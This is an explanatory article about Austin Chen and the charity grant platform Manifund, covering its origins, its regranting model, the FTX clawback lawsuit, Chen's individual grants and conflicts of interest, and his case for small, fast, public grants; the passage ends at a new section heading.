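# Austin Chen's grants and public writing at Manifund

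## Who is Austin Chen, and how does money move through Manifund?

Austin Chen is a software engineer who runs Manifund, a US charity whose website lets donors fund charitable projects based on public proposals. Much of the money goes to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Manifund grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Chen also makes grants on the site, mostly of $10,000 or less, and writes that philanthropists should give small sums quickly and explain their reasons publicly.

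In the comments on Manifund's 2023 launch announcement, Chen says he moved from Google to Streamlit, a software startup, and then founded Manifold. He and two co-founders started Manifold in December 2021. It is a website where anyone can open a prediction market, in which users bet on whether something will happen and the market price is an estimate of its probability. Chen later wrote in *Will I regret leaving Manifold?* that his plan had been to build a giant technology company, get rich and give it all to charity.

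He wrote that note on 2 April, the day he left. He didn't give the year, but 2024 fits because he lists regranting, which Manifund began in mid-2023, among the things it had already piloted, and thanks his colleagues for "the last couple years". He left partly because the work had shrunk to tweaking sign-up flows and trying to get more daily users. He had also hoped that prediction markets would become a way for groups to make decisions, but had concluded that a yes-or-no market carries too little information to guide those decisions. Even Manifold's staff did not use their markets to run the company. He also expected AI systems to take over most betting and forecasting. He planned to focus on Manifund in the longer term, but said he did not yet know which of its experiments he would build on.

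### How Manifund began

Before the Manifund website existed, Chen's team set up a charity called Manifold for Charity, which is still Manifund's legal name, so that traders on Manifold could give their winnings to a charity of their choice. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker funded by the crypto exchange FTX, approved $500,000 for the idea around April 2022. In *What happened to impact markets?*, Chen recalls that this was only a side project of Manifold at the time.

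The website began with a request from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and had just run the first round of ACX Grants for his readers' projects. Alexander wanted to try other ways of choosing what to fund, and Chen suspects Alexander hated picking the winners himself. Both men liked the idea of an impact market, in which investors fund charitable projects early and later funders repay them if the projects succeed. Around February 2023, Alexander asked Manifold to build one for a round of small forecasting grants. Chen and the programmer Rachel Weinberg had a first version of the site running in less than two weeks.

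Then they had nothing to do for six months, because nobody could judge the projects until the grantees had finished working. During that time Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, asked whether Manifund would organise regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to chosen individuals (regrantors), who each decide which projects to fund. The Future Fund had distributed about $100 million this way in six months, by Manifund's count. Chen agreed with Aschenbrenner that regranting was the Future Fund's best idea, and in mid-2023 Aschenbrenner introduced him to a willing donor.

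That donor, who stayed anonymous, gave $1.5 million. Smaller grants from other funders brought Manifund's total to about $2 million, to be distributed by 14 regrantors with budgets of between $50,000 and $400,000 each. The regrantors were volunteers, whereas the Future Fund had paid its regrantors. Chen and his colleagues worried that pay might create bad incentives, and postponed the decision. At the same time, they let anyone post a proposal on the site. Manifund still combines regranting with this open call today.

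### The path of a grant

A grant usually begins with a public proposal that describes the project, how much money its founders want, and the minimum they must raise before Manifund pays out anything. Manifund now runs proposals through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, and uses the results to flag projects and make some of them less visible. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chen said the reason was the volume of poor AI-written submissions.

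Donors and regrantors then make offers, much as backers do on Kickstarter. Regrantors can also invite proposals. Neel Nanda, who made the largest regrant of the 2025 cycle ($200,000 to Forethought, a group that studies how society might handle superintelligent AI), wrote that he had asked Forethought to apply. A small offer can matter a lot when a project is just short of its minimum. On his Manifund profile, Chen recently recommended $1,500 for an attempt to build a company run by AI, to bring the proposal up to its minimum.

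Formally, regrantors only recommend grants. The charity already holds the money, and Manifund's staff check that each grant is legitimate, legal and consistent with the charity's mission before they release it. The March 2025 version of Manifund's programme rules allows a veto for any reason, though the staff expect to defer to the regrantor most of the time. The rules generally exclude political campaigns and lobbying, and they allow grants to for-profit companies only after extra checks. Regrantors may sometimes fund projects they advise, subject to a stricter standard, but they normally may not use grants to pay their own salaries.

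Once Manifund approves a grant, the money appears in the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. In 2023 Manifund's staff expected most regrants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. Manifund now promises "days instead of weeks" on its home page.

Many recipients also benefit from Manifund's status as a charity. Manifund offers fiscal sponsorship, meaning that it receives and pays out money for projects with no charitable status of their own, so a US donor can support a lone researcher through a registered charity. People who use the site have to accept publicity, because Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and recipient, the sum, the project description and the regrantor's reasons. It sends people with sensitive projects to other funders.

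A project often receives its money through several grants. For example, the index of grants in Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists several to AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers and demonstrations of AI. In June 2025, Chen and Thomas Larsen gave it $10,000 each, and Nanda gave $5,000. Joel Becker added $20,000 in July, another $20,000 in October and $32,000 in December. Those four regrantors gave $97,000 of the $98,000 the project raised.

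### Chen's several jobs

Chen turns up at more than one point on this path, and the money he is handling belongs to different people each time.

As a regrantor, Chen spends a budget assigned by Manifund. In 2023 it was $50,000, at the bottom of the range. Chen said its main purpose was to make him use his own product, because he could hardly build a good tool for regrantors without making regrants. A commenter suggested that $5,000 or $10,000 would be enough for that. Chen replied that $10,000 pays for a month or two of someone's salary, so it amounts to a single grant. More recently, he has recommended funding through the Sunlight and Community Choice programmes on the site.

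As a reviewer, Chen approves grants that other people have chosen to make. This is easy to confuse with funding because he sometimes announces both in the same comment. On AI Digest's proposal, he wrote that he was "excited to approve this project, and contribute a bit of funding myself". He contributed $10,000 as a regrantor, while his approval allowed the project to receive everyone else's money. Because Manifund readily defers to its regrantors, that approval is weak evidence that he would have picked the project himself.

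Chen also raises money from outside donors for the regrantors, who decide where it goes. The programme rules list his address for anyone who wants to add to the regrantors' budgets, and donors of about $50,000 or more can nominate regrantors who share their values.

Chen's writing doesn't move money directly. It appears in the same newsletter as his colleagues' writing, so readers need the byline to tell which posts are his. Chen wrote the essay on impact markets. Caroline Ellison, the former head of FTX's sister trading firm Alameda Research, wrote the hiring notice *Work at Manifund or Mox* (Carol N, 2026). She worked at Manifund for two months under a pseudonym before *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) disclosed who she was.

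Chen holds so many jobs because there has been almost nobody else to do them. *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* (Toon, 2026) quotes a post in which Chen said that before Ellison arrived, the people behind Manifund were "just me". Carol N put the staff in September 2026 at about two full-time posts, with another four at a sister project. For some time, then, Chen may well have checked his own regrants. The main safeguard against that is the public record of each grant, which works only if somebody reads it.

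### Totals and finances

By July 2026, Manifund had paid out $5.1 million through regranting, in 331 grants to 201 projects, on the recommendation of 22 regrantors. Grants averaged about $15,000 and ranged from $50 to Nanda's $200,000. In the cycle from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, regrantors made 146 grants and used $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget, so the early worry that they would be slow to spend seems to have passed.

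By late November 2026, Manifund had paid $18 million to 520 projects, by its own count. Regranting accounted for $5.64 million of that, a little under a third. Some of the rest comes from donors who give directly to a proposal. Manifund also handles the logistics of other people's programmes, such as ACX Grants.

Manifund allocated about $2 million in 2023, according to its review of that year. In autumn 2026, Chen estimated that it had moved around $10 million in a year. He gave the figure to show how small Manifund is compared with the $1 billion to $10 billion he thinks effective altruists move annually. Manifund's share of funding for new AI safety projects is larger, though he says it is not the biggest funder there either.

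Little of this money is Manifund's to spend. Its main income is a 5% fee that it takes when it matches projects with donors. Under the 2025 rules, large donors are asked to cover this fee. On $10 million a year, the fee would bring in at most $500,000. Chen says that he has never drawn a salary from Manifund, and that it has never had a grant from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

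In the same comments, Chen put Manifund's total assets at $6 million to $8 million, depending on how one counts. Most of that was in donors' accounts or belonged to particular programmes. About $400,000 was unrestricted, enough for three to six months.

The biggest drain on it is Mox, a coworking and events space in San Francisco. Chen started Mox because so much AI work happens in the city, while the AI safety hubs were all in Berkeley. Manifund also runs Surplus, an incubator that gives seed funding, mentorship and desks at Mox to founders who build software for the public good.

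### The FTX grant and the lawsuit

The $500,000 that started the charity has become its largest legal problem. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the managers of its bankrupt estate have been trying to recover money for its creditors. OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Manifold Markets Inc* (2024) reports that four companies from the FTX group, including Alameda Research, sued in the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware on 8 November 2024 over $508,000 in "fraudulent transfers". The term does not necessarily accuse the recipient of wrongdoing, because US bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim certain payments that a company made while insolvent and without getting fair value in return, even if the recipient acted honestly.

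The estate first sued only Manifold Markets, the company behind the prediction site. In July 2025 it added the charity as a defendant and raised its demand by exactly $1 million, to at least $1,508,000, according to *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026). The Future Fund had separately invested $1 million in Manifold Markets, for which Alameda received shares. The estate is probably now seeking that money too, although Piancey does not say what the extra sum covers.

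Chen stresses that the $500,000 was a grant and that most of it is gone. Manifund ran the programme for about two years, letting successful traders choose which charities received donations. The largest amounts went to three organisations:

| Recipient | What it does | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | recommends charities to donors | $61,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks | $38,000 |
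| Rethink Priorities | researches which causes deserve money | $27,000 |

Together they received about $126,000, a quarter of the grant, so the rest of what Manifund paid out must have gone to many smaller recipients. Manifund offered to return whatever remained. Chen doesn't say how much that was, but says he hopes to write an account of the whole programme someday.

For comparison, Chen cites Lightcone, the non-profit that runs the forum LessWrong. Lightcone received about $4.2 million from the Future Fund, returned about $1.7 million, and perhaps spent another $0.6 million on legal fees. A settlement at the same rate, roughly 40% of the original grant, would cost Manifund about $200,000, or half its unrestricted money. Repaying the full $500,000 would take more unrestricted money than Manifund has. Some members of the Effective Altruism Forum have urged Chen to return the whole grant regardless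 of what a court might order, and he has said he is considering a range of options. As of his latest comments, in autumn 2026, the case was still in litigation, and he expected it might continue for months or longer.

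## What has he funded himself, and for what reasons?

Chen made 30 grants as a regrantor between April 2025 and June 2026, totaling about $92,000. They were a fifth of the grants in Manifund's index for the period, but less than 5% of the money. Only Ryan Kidd made more grants. Chen's median grant was about $2,500 and his largest were $10,000, while the other regrantors' grants averaged about $16,000.

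The table groups the 30 grants by project title. The index rounds most sums to the nearest thousand dollars, so the totals are approximate.

| Kind of project | Grants | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and AI explainers | 5 | $23,000 | AI Digest ($10,000), the AI 2027 team ($5,000), Calibration City ($5,000) |
| Communities, training and incubators | 5 | $22,000 | Civitech Incubator ($10,000), Safe AI Germany ($5,000) |
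| Technical research and tools | 9 | $18,250 | Coordinal Research ($5,000), thebes' model tinkering ($3,000), TransformerLens ($2,000), Split Personality Training ($1,000) |
| Writing, film and other media | 4 | $18,000 | Asterisk AI Blogging Fellowship ($10,000), a feature film ($3,000), a musical ($3,000) |
| Causes outside AI | 7 | $10,400 | organ donation ($5,000), Coursetexts ($3,000), ending the culling of male chicks ($400) |

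Other regrantors also backed 15 of the 29 projects that Chen chose (he gave to one of the 29 twice). He put about $51,000 into those 15, and the other regrantors put in about $360,000. He was the only regrantor, though not necessarily the only donor, on the remaining 14, which include nearly all of his projects outside AI. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* also lists a $100,000 grant to the organ donation project, which helps would-be donors whom hospitals have turned away for minor health problems.

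Only part of his earlier giving is easy to trace. He committed $20,000 of his 2023 budget to Lantern Bioworks, a dental company, and Manifund records $2,500 from him that July for Neuronpedia, now a tool for studying the inner workings of AI models. He also initiated a $10,000 retroactive grant, a reward for finished work, to Karl Yang for starting VaccinateCA, which helped Californians find Covid vaccines. Manifund reported at the time that Chen wanted to hold VaccinateCA up as an example and tell others that Manifund would fund similar projects. He particularly liked how fast its founders had moved.

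### Four AI safety grants

Chen gave AI Digest $10,000, enough to run the project for less than five days on the smallest budget it proposed. In *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, the team asked for $0.8 million to keep going for a year from May 2025, $1.5 million to grow, or $2.3 million to grow quickly. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $550,000 for the site and told the team it might cover most or all of the $0.8 million. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027* and advises the project, gave $100,000 outside Manifund.

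Chen gave to Sage, the charity behind AI Digest, because he thought it was one of the few AI safety groups that could "ship great software products". He had followed it since Fatebook, its forecasting tool. He thought the team was still working out what its audience wanted, but the pace of its releases impressed him.

Joel Becker, the project's largest backer among the regrantors, wrote that Chen was also "a bit concerned" that other funders could easily consider AI Digest, so Manifund had no particular advantage in funding it. This concern is on record only because Becker disagreed with it. He thought those funders were too timid and treated the AI Village, in which several AI agents work towards a shared goal in public, as a way to publicise AI safety, when its real promise was scientific. The list of other donors supports Chen's view that others would fund the site, but it doesn't settle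 Becker's point about how much funding the project deserved.

Asterisk magazine's blogging fellowship was a better fit for grants of this size. It was meant to help people who already understood some AI topic start writing about it publicly. Asterisk wanted $40,000 for a contractor to develop and run it, and $30,000 for stipends. Chen gave $10,000 and wrote that he hoped others would join. Neel Nanda gave the other $60,000 after talking through the plans with one of the organisers.

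Chen thought that getting more people to blog about AI was "a straightforwardly good idea", and that Asterisk's own articles were consistently excellent. He also argued that training writers mattered at least as much as the posts they would produce. Manifund had struggled to find people who could write clearly about the projects it funds, so it stood to benefit from the fellowship too. Nanda's reasons were closer to an ordinary grant assessment. He had run similar programmes, thought the methods for keeping fellows on track were sound, and knew several promising people who wanted to take part.

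In *AI Blogging Fellowship*, Asterisk advertised a six-week course from 24 August to 6 October, with three posts per fellow. According to its account on the site, Asterisk did not withdraw the $70,000 until at least eight months after the donations, when the course was over. The early promise of money probably mattered more to it than early cash. Asterisk had also said that it was mostly funded by Open Philanthropy and did not want its fellows to seem tied to one donor. Chen's grant could help with that problem no matter when Asterisk withdrew the money.

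Chen was more cautious about a feature film on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of their future by handing more and more decisions to AI. In *Development of a Cautionary Tale Feature Film about Gradual Disempowerment*, the film-maker Salaba asked for $100,000 to $200,000 to develop a script, a test video and a production plan. Making the film would cost another $2 million, and promoting and distributing it would cost $3 million to $5 million more. Chen made "a small initial offer" of $2,500.

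Chen liked Petr Salaba's earlier videos for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and hoped that generative AI would make good cinematography cheaper. He also pointed out that people in AI safety mostly write essays, while the public watches far more video than they do. On the other hand, he had no expertise in video, the whole plan was expensive, and this round would pay only for an early demonstration. Patel's ordinary filmed interviews also seemed more popular than the AI-generated documentaries. Chen expected other donors to be keen, because videos had done well on Manifund before.

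Gavin Leech, another regrantor, gave $97,480. Chen's $2,500 and a $20 donation brought the total to $100,000. Leech disclosed that he had worked with Salaba on the Patel videos. Chen asked who would keep the profits if the film became a hit. Salaba replied that they would probably go back to charitable funding or pay for more educational films, but left the details until the end of the development phase.

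Later in 2026, Chen backed Rachel Shu's attempt to build a company run by AI. He recommended $1,500 on his Manifund profile, following an earlier $100. He had become interested in companies that AI systems might own as well as run, and was waiting to see whether Delaware would pass a law on them. This is probably the proposal discussed in Fortune (2026), which argued that a legal identity would give courts a defined entity to hold responsible and order to pay damages when an AI agent causes harm. Chen noted that traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of the law passing before July 2027 at about 20%, though few people were trading.

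In the meantime, Chen wanted somebody to try it under existing company law. His aims differed somewhat from Shu's, as he was less interested in demonstrating frightening capabilities than in whether the company could make a profit in the real world. He thought the idea deserved a small sum to get an attempt started sooner, and he left part of the minimum funding for other donors.

### What persuades him

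Chen likes projects that already work. In 2024, when Manifund opened an impact market for projects that had applied to ACX Grants, he picked three for investors in a post on the Manifund team's favourites. One was a game in which players tried to tell whether they were talking to a person or to GPT-4. Its creator had already "built & shipped" it, and it had become so popular that he had to shut it down because of the cost. Chen called these rare qualities in a grant proposal.

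He seems to care even more about who is doing the work. In 2024 he also picked a plan by Balsa Research, a think tank founded by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, to commission an economic study of repealing the Jones Act, a US shipping law. Chen said he had only a layman's understanding of economics and policy, and he doubted that publishing in top journals would change much. He recommended the project anyway because he trusted Mowshowitz and a colleague to find the right approach. He was also sceptical of educational projects in general, but he recommended a book on education because its author had won Astral Codex Ten's book review contest with an essay on the subject.

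The four AI safety grants follow the same pattern. Only AI Digest had a finished product that Chen could try. The fellowship was new, the film had not been made and the AI-run company was an experiment. In those three cases he was betting on the people, and he could usually judge them by public work, namely Asterisk's articles and Salaba's videos. Surplus, the incubator he organises, similarly asks for founders who are fast, scrappy and dedicated to their craft, and who work in public.

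This is a sensible way to choose when a grant is too small to justify weeks of research, but it favours people whose work Chen already follows over strangers with good plans. He does make exceptions. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he described a Chinese-speaking student whose AI-written proposal had put him off, but who received a small grant from him after they talked further.

Chen also likes to offer a small amount early and leave room for other funders, as he did with the film and the AI-run company. The index contains only a little evidence that he does this regularly. He gave $2,000 to Agent Island, which tests how AI agents cooperate and compete, three months before Kidd gave $3,000. But he followed Kidd and Nanda by a month on TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, and Thomas Larsen and Nanda commented on AI Digest's proposal before he did.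 Even where Chen came first, it is hard to know whether he persuaded anyone. Leech, for example, already knew Salaba's work better than Chen did.

### Investments

Chen sometimes prefers investing in a project to giving it a grant. In 2023 he put $20,000, or 40% of his budget, into Lantern Bioworks, which wanted to prevent tooth decay with a genetically engineered mouth bacterium. The bacterium does not produce the lactic acid that causes cavities, and its developers hoped it would crowd out the strains that do. The FTX Future Fund had promised the project $120,000 but collapsed before paying.

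The founder, Aaron Silverbook, had asked for donations. Chen asked whether he would instead accept a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity"), under which an investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next raises money. Silverbook agreed, and the regrantor Isaak Freeman matched Chen's $20,000. Rachel Weinberg, who approved the project for Manifund, wrote that any profits would return to Chen's and Freeman's regranting budgets, so neither would gain personally. Contributions from other users would remain ordinary donations.

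The investment probably went through. When Weinberg said that Silverbook still had an agreement to sign, he answered "Signed!" She then explained that she meant Manifund's standard grant agreement, which was separate from the SAFE, and he signed that too. His first answer therefore seems to refer to the SAFE, but nobody in the thread confirmed this.

The company did receive the money. Silverbook later reported spending all of it, and more, to acquire the bacterium from Oragenics, which held it, instead of recreating it as planned. Lantern then offered an early version through a clinic in Honduras. In Astral Codex Ten's *Updates on Lumina Probiotic*, Scott Alexander reported that tests had ruled out the worry that the bacterium's alcohol would set off a breathalyser. But the strain had failed to establish itself in the presence of active cavities, and a writer on LessWrong had just suggested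 that it might raise the risk of oral cancer. Alexander found the cancer calculation too vague and too new to judge.

Chen's grant to Coordinal Research later became an investment. In spring 2025, its two founders were seeking money for software that would automate AI safety research, and planned to run the project as a non-profit. They had working prototypes, which cost about $100 in computing per research task. Chen gave $5,000 and Kidd $10,000, and the project raised about $125,000 in total. The founders then registered a for-profit company instead and converted the entire sum into a SAFE. One of them, Ronak Mehta, wrote on his Manifund profile that Manifund would return any proceeds to the donors' accounts on the site, in proportion to what each had given. Chen's share would be 4%.

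There may never be any proceeds, because Mehta announced in 2026 that he was winding the company down. Over a month of work and about $30,000 of computing, his system had raised its average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, from 0.547 to 1.624. But a friend who tried the public version could not work out how to use it, AI companies were building similar tools faster, and Coefficient Giving turned down his request for $1 million. He had also parted with two co-founders.

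Mehta concluded that grants too small for the work may do more harm than good, because they keep a founder trying without enough money to succeed. That is uncomfortable for anyone who gives $5,000 at a time, but it isn't quite a criticism of Chen's grant, since Mehta found that even the full $125,000 could not pay two Bay Area salaries for more than six months after computing and contractors. His conclusion suggests that a small grant is safer when it completes a budget, as it did for Asterisk's fellowship, than when the founder must start fundraising again almost immediately.

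Chen's stake in Pangram, which makes the AI-text detector Manifund uses, is different because he bought it with his own money. In a comment on an essay about the detector, he disclosed the $10,000 investment and said the software had helped Manifund. He would keep any profit, and Manifund's use of Pangram advertises it in a small way, so he has a personal reason to keep using it. But one small charity must have only a slight effect on the company's value.

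His comments do not read like a sales pitch. He accepted the essay's argument that Pangram's advertised accuracy of 99.9% was overstated, and he sympathised with people who use AI because English is not their first language. In April 2026 he had also given $500 of regranting money to TELL, another AI detector. But Pangram affects which proposals donors see on Manifund, so an applicant whose project it hides would have good reason to want the disclosure on the site itself.

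### Conflicts of interest

Chen is often specific when he discloses his ties to the people he funds. When he proposed investing in Lantern, he noted that Silverbook had invested in Manifold. When he backed the AI-run company, he wrote that Shu had been the director of Mox and, for a time, his housemate. She had since left for Sparrow, a group building an AI safety hub in Washington. The disclosure lets other donors discount his recommendation, and with only $1,600 at stake, little is lost if they do.

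*One year of Mox, and fundraising for year 2* (Manifund, 2026) lists $500,000 in grant funding from Manifund to Mox, more than five times the total of Chen's 30 regrants. None of the grants in the regranting index went to Mox, so Manifund decided on this funding separately. Chen ran Manifund and had founded Mox.

In an early appeal for donations, Chen wrote that leaders at several AI safety hubs and at Open Philanthropy had agreed that San Francisco should have one, but hoped somebody else would build it. If so, Manifund's own project had no rival applicant, but Manifund also had no easy way to tell whether $500,000 was a good price.

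Other people have been willing to pay for Mox, which is some evidence that it was worth funding. By March 2026, it had 183 active members, had earned $600,000, and had received $300,000 from the donor Craig Falls and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. It was spending about $1.2 million a year, less than the cheapest of its original plans. However, Mox has acknowledged missing all its first-year funding goals, which suggests that outside funders were much less enthusiastic than Manifund. It said it had raised $550,000 in total, which is hard to reconcile with $800,000 in grants unless that total leaves out part of Manifund's own contribution.

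Mox also brings Chen into regular contact with people he might fund. The same March 2026 post listed Mehta among the members who were often there, a year after Chen's grant to Coordinal. In comments on LessWrong, Chen said that Mox had rented rooms to leading AI labs for staff retreats and had let protest organisers use the space for free. He defended charging the labs more, saying that the income subsidises groups with less money.

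More recently, Chen has himself been recommended for a grant. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, set up Lightcone Commons, where evaluators publish their funding choices and donors decide whose to follow. In its first round, Lightcone Commons recommended $813,000 for Mox. Chen's reading of the results is that Mowshowitz was the evaluator responsible for the whole amount.

Chen and Mowshowitz had supported each other's work before. Chen recommended Balsa to investors in a 2024 post that also described Mowshowitz as a Manifund regrantor. There is no sign of a bargain between them, and in a field this small, people who admire each other's work often end up judging it. But Mowshowitz's recommendation is weaker evidence of Mox's quality than a stranger's would be.

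Chen thanked the evaluators and funders, then criticised the system that had just helped him. He asked how Lightcone chose its evaluators and which donors had paid, and suggested that too many of the evaluators shared Lightcone's outlook. He thought an evaluator deserved perhaps 1% to 10% of the credit for a recommendation, and the funders most of the rest. He also thought anonymous giving could be dangerous if it became normal, because society needs to know who paid for a project that turns out badly. He acknowledged that Manifund had made the same compromise by not naming the funders behind its past AI safety regranting, and said he remained unhappy about it.

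## Why does he favour small, fast and public grants?

Chen makes his case piecemeal, in newsletters, forum comments and replies to critics. Manifund's fundraising posts argue along the same lines on behalf of the organisation, and his colleagues have their own versions. The phrase "mere months matter", for example, comes from Jesse Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?*

In a comment on LessWrong, Chen wrote that Manifund values moving money quickly "to almost a sacred level". His reason is that a founder who learns a month sooner that money is coming can often start hiring a month sooner. He came to this view by watching the Future Fund and Fast Grants, which made quick grants for Covid research, and by applying for money himself. Manifund once asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work, for up to $1.2 million. It waited about five months for a decision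 and got $90,000. Chen thought that year was unusually slow, and said earlier rounds had taken two or three months.

This argument is strongest for people who would take another job if they had to wait for a grant. An established group with savings loses much less by waiting. Manifund is also fast only for projects that somebody wants to fund. Chen says the platform doesn't guarantee a review or a reply, so an applicant nobody picks may never get the clear refusal that a slower fund would eventually send.

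### One person or a committee

Manifund said in its 2023 launch announcement that regranting needs less overhead because one person is responsible for each budget. A commenter with experience of the Long-Term Future Fund preferred that fund's system, in which several people score a proposal and the average score decides. Chen replied that working together was generally good but took time, and that he would lean towards moving faster for grants below about $20,000. He agreed that voting made sense above some threshold, perhaps $100,000. All 30 of his recent grants are well below both figures. Nanda's $200,000 grant to Forethought is above both, so by Chen's standard it might have needed a second opinion.

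In announcing its 2025 regrantors, Manifund also said that people who decide alone make more speculative grants. When judges' scores are averaged, a project that one judge loves and four find dull tends to be rejected, but a regrantor who loves it can fund it. A regrantor can also fund a project that the other four would have been right to reject. That risk is usually tolerable for a $5,000 grant, unless the project could do harm out of proportion to its budget.

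The same announcement includes a rule from startup investing, "Fund people, not projects", which fits how Chen chooses his own grants. He wrote on LessWrong that about 80% of what Manifund funded was AI safety work and that he had little ability to judge its quality himself, which gives him another reason to rely on people. Giving budgets to experts is a reasonable response, but it makes it hard for him to notice when an expert is wrong.

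### Too few funders

Chen thinks AI safety funding is "way too centralized" and that the field suffers for it. Coefficient Giving does dominate that funding, and it is far larger than Manifund. According to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), it made about $840 million in grants in 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety.

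He blames delays mostly on the way funding is organised, not on the funders. When he was raising money for Surplus and Mox, he ran into what he calls "funder chicken", where two funders each ask why the other isn't paying, and weeks or months go by. He would like funders to compete to be first, as startup investors do.

But adding more funders could make the problem worse, because each would have more others to wait for. Investors hurry because the early ones get shares on better terms. A donor who gives first gets some credit at most, and may save a slower donor the expense. Chen's remedy therefore depends on giving funders a reason to hurry, or on regrantors who are willing to go first anyway.

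More funders also help less if they all know the same people. Commenters made this point in 2023, and Manifund agreed that too many of its first regrantors came from the San Francisco Bay Area. By 2025 it noted with some pride that many of its new regrantors were former grantees. Jacobin complains that effective altruist money circulates within a small subculture built around the tech industry, and a grantee who becomes a grantmaker is an example of that. Recruiting former grantees is also a sensible way to find people who know the field. Manifund said it was looking for regrantors in London and China as well as the Bay Area, which would widen the search more than adding ten more people from San Francisco.

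### The first $100,000 and the last

In an appeal for its 2026 programme, Manifund claimed that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". Chen may not have written that sentence, since the appeal was made in the organisation's name, but much of his case for regranting depends on a similar claim.

The claim assumes that a professional funds the best projects first and, by the end of the budget, is choosing among projects that are barely worth funding. It also assumes that the part-timer knows of a few good projects the professional hasn't seen. The part-timer doesn't have to be a better judge, because the comparison is between the part-timer's best leads and the professional's weakest grants.

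Suppose the professional's last $100,000 does 2 units of good per dollar and the part-timer's first $100,000 does 3. Now suppose the professional would have funded half of the part-timer's projects anyway. On that half, the part-timer has only saved the professional some money. If the professional spends that money on other projects worth about 2 units per dollar, the part-timer's average is 2.5, still above the professional's 2. If the professional leaves the money unspent, the part-timer's average is 1.5, which is below it.

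Chen's description of the field is closer to the second case, because he says Coefficient Giving and other large funders have a lot of money they haven't spent. Regrantors therefore need to find projects that those funders would miss or refuse. Manifund asks for this in its guidance, where it says it prefers grants within a regrantor's own network and is less keen on organisations that have already raised $1 million.

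The unspent money also supports Manifund's case. If a large funder lacks staff time, giving it another $100,000 achieves very little, and a donor may do better by giving the money to a part-time grantmaker of only average skill.

The claim fails when part-timers overrate their friends' projects, or when a project takes weeks of expert work to judge. It also doesn't cover a part-timer's second $100,000. Under Manifund's more ambitious plan for 2026, 15 proven regrantors would start with $200,000 each, so their track records would have to justify the second half.

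### Gavin Leech's review

Leech's review of AI safety research had already received a small regrant through Manifund when a post by Chen brought it to the attention of Matt Putz at Open Philanthropy, which decided to fund it too. Putz thanked Chen for the post but pointed out that the project was already eligible for an open call at Open Philanthropy.

Chen replied that he could not speak for Leech, but he had been vaguely aware of the call himself and had not thought it an obvious fit. Its examples seemed to him to be about reaching the general public, while Leech was writing for people already in effective altruism. Chen also believed that Open Philanthropy mostly wanted requests above $100,000. He guessed that applying would take between three hours and two days, and thought the answer would take three months.

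He added that he was "evidently wrong on all these points", since Open Philanthropy was going to fund the review. He suggested that the call should list some past grants and their sizes, and tell applicants how long the form would take. In a later reply, he was glad to learn that the team could make small grants quickly. He also admitted that he had skimmed "3 months or less" and remembered it as "about 3 months".

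The episode supports Chen's view on private knowledge. Open Philanthropy wanted to fund work like this but had not found it, and a public post solved the problem for almost nothing. The episode gives less support to his views on slow, centralised funders, because Open Philanthropy was willing to make a small grant, and a clearer web page might have worked as well as a regrant. Still, Chen's job is to know where projects can get money, so if he misread the call, researchers with fewer contacts probably did too.

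### Public reasons and public praise

In the comments on the 2023 launch, Chen said that in an ideal world almost nothing would be private, except perhaps dangerous information such as how to make a bomb. He thought this attitude had been very good for Manifold. In a recorded conversation with the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand, he discussed how publishing Manifold's salaries and other company information had helped it recruit staff and attract users. He put the chance that Manifund would become less open within a year at about 30%, but more than three years later it still publishes its grants.

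Making a grant public helps the project find another funder, as Leech's did. It also gives outsiders something to check. Chen wishes Coefficient Giving would publish its internal analyses of grants above $10 million, because even rough estimates would be much better than nothing.

The drawbacks of public grants fall mainly on applicants. One commenter in 2023 noted that a grant to a John Smith is hard to find with a search engine, while someone with an unusual name may have to explain their grant to employers for years. People with something sensitive to disclose may not apply, and nobody would know which projects Manifund had missed as a result.

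Publicly stated reasons for funding a project can also become advertising for it. In July 2023, Chen's praise for a proposal by Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, led to a dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum. The complaint was that the praise promoted her one-sidedly in what was also a request for money. People in the thread also argued about how much any of them knew of her earlier work with Harvard's effective altruism group.

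The Manifund update mixed news with salesmanship. It introduced the regrantor Joel Becker as the most profitable forecaster on Manifold and the owner of "the best karaoke voice I've ever heard". It followed this with a request for donations to fund more regrantors, including an advocate of an AI moratorium. The same update let users vote grants up or down, which gave sceptics an easy way to disagree. But donors who rely on a grantmaker's published reasons also need to read the doubts, which enthusiastic writing tends to leave out. Chen's later notes on the feature film and the AI-run company are better in this respect, because he included his doubts and his personal ties.

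### The case for companies

Chen's doubts about central funders also lead him to favour businesses. In July 2026 he and Ellison published *Don't default to nonprofit* (Carol N and Austin, 2026), an essay for people starting AI safety projects. Chen noted on the forum that Ellison, writing as Carol, was its primary author.

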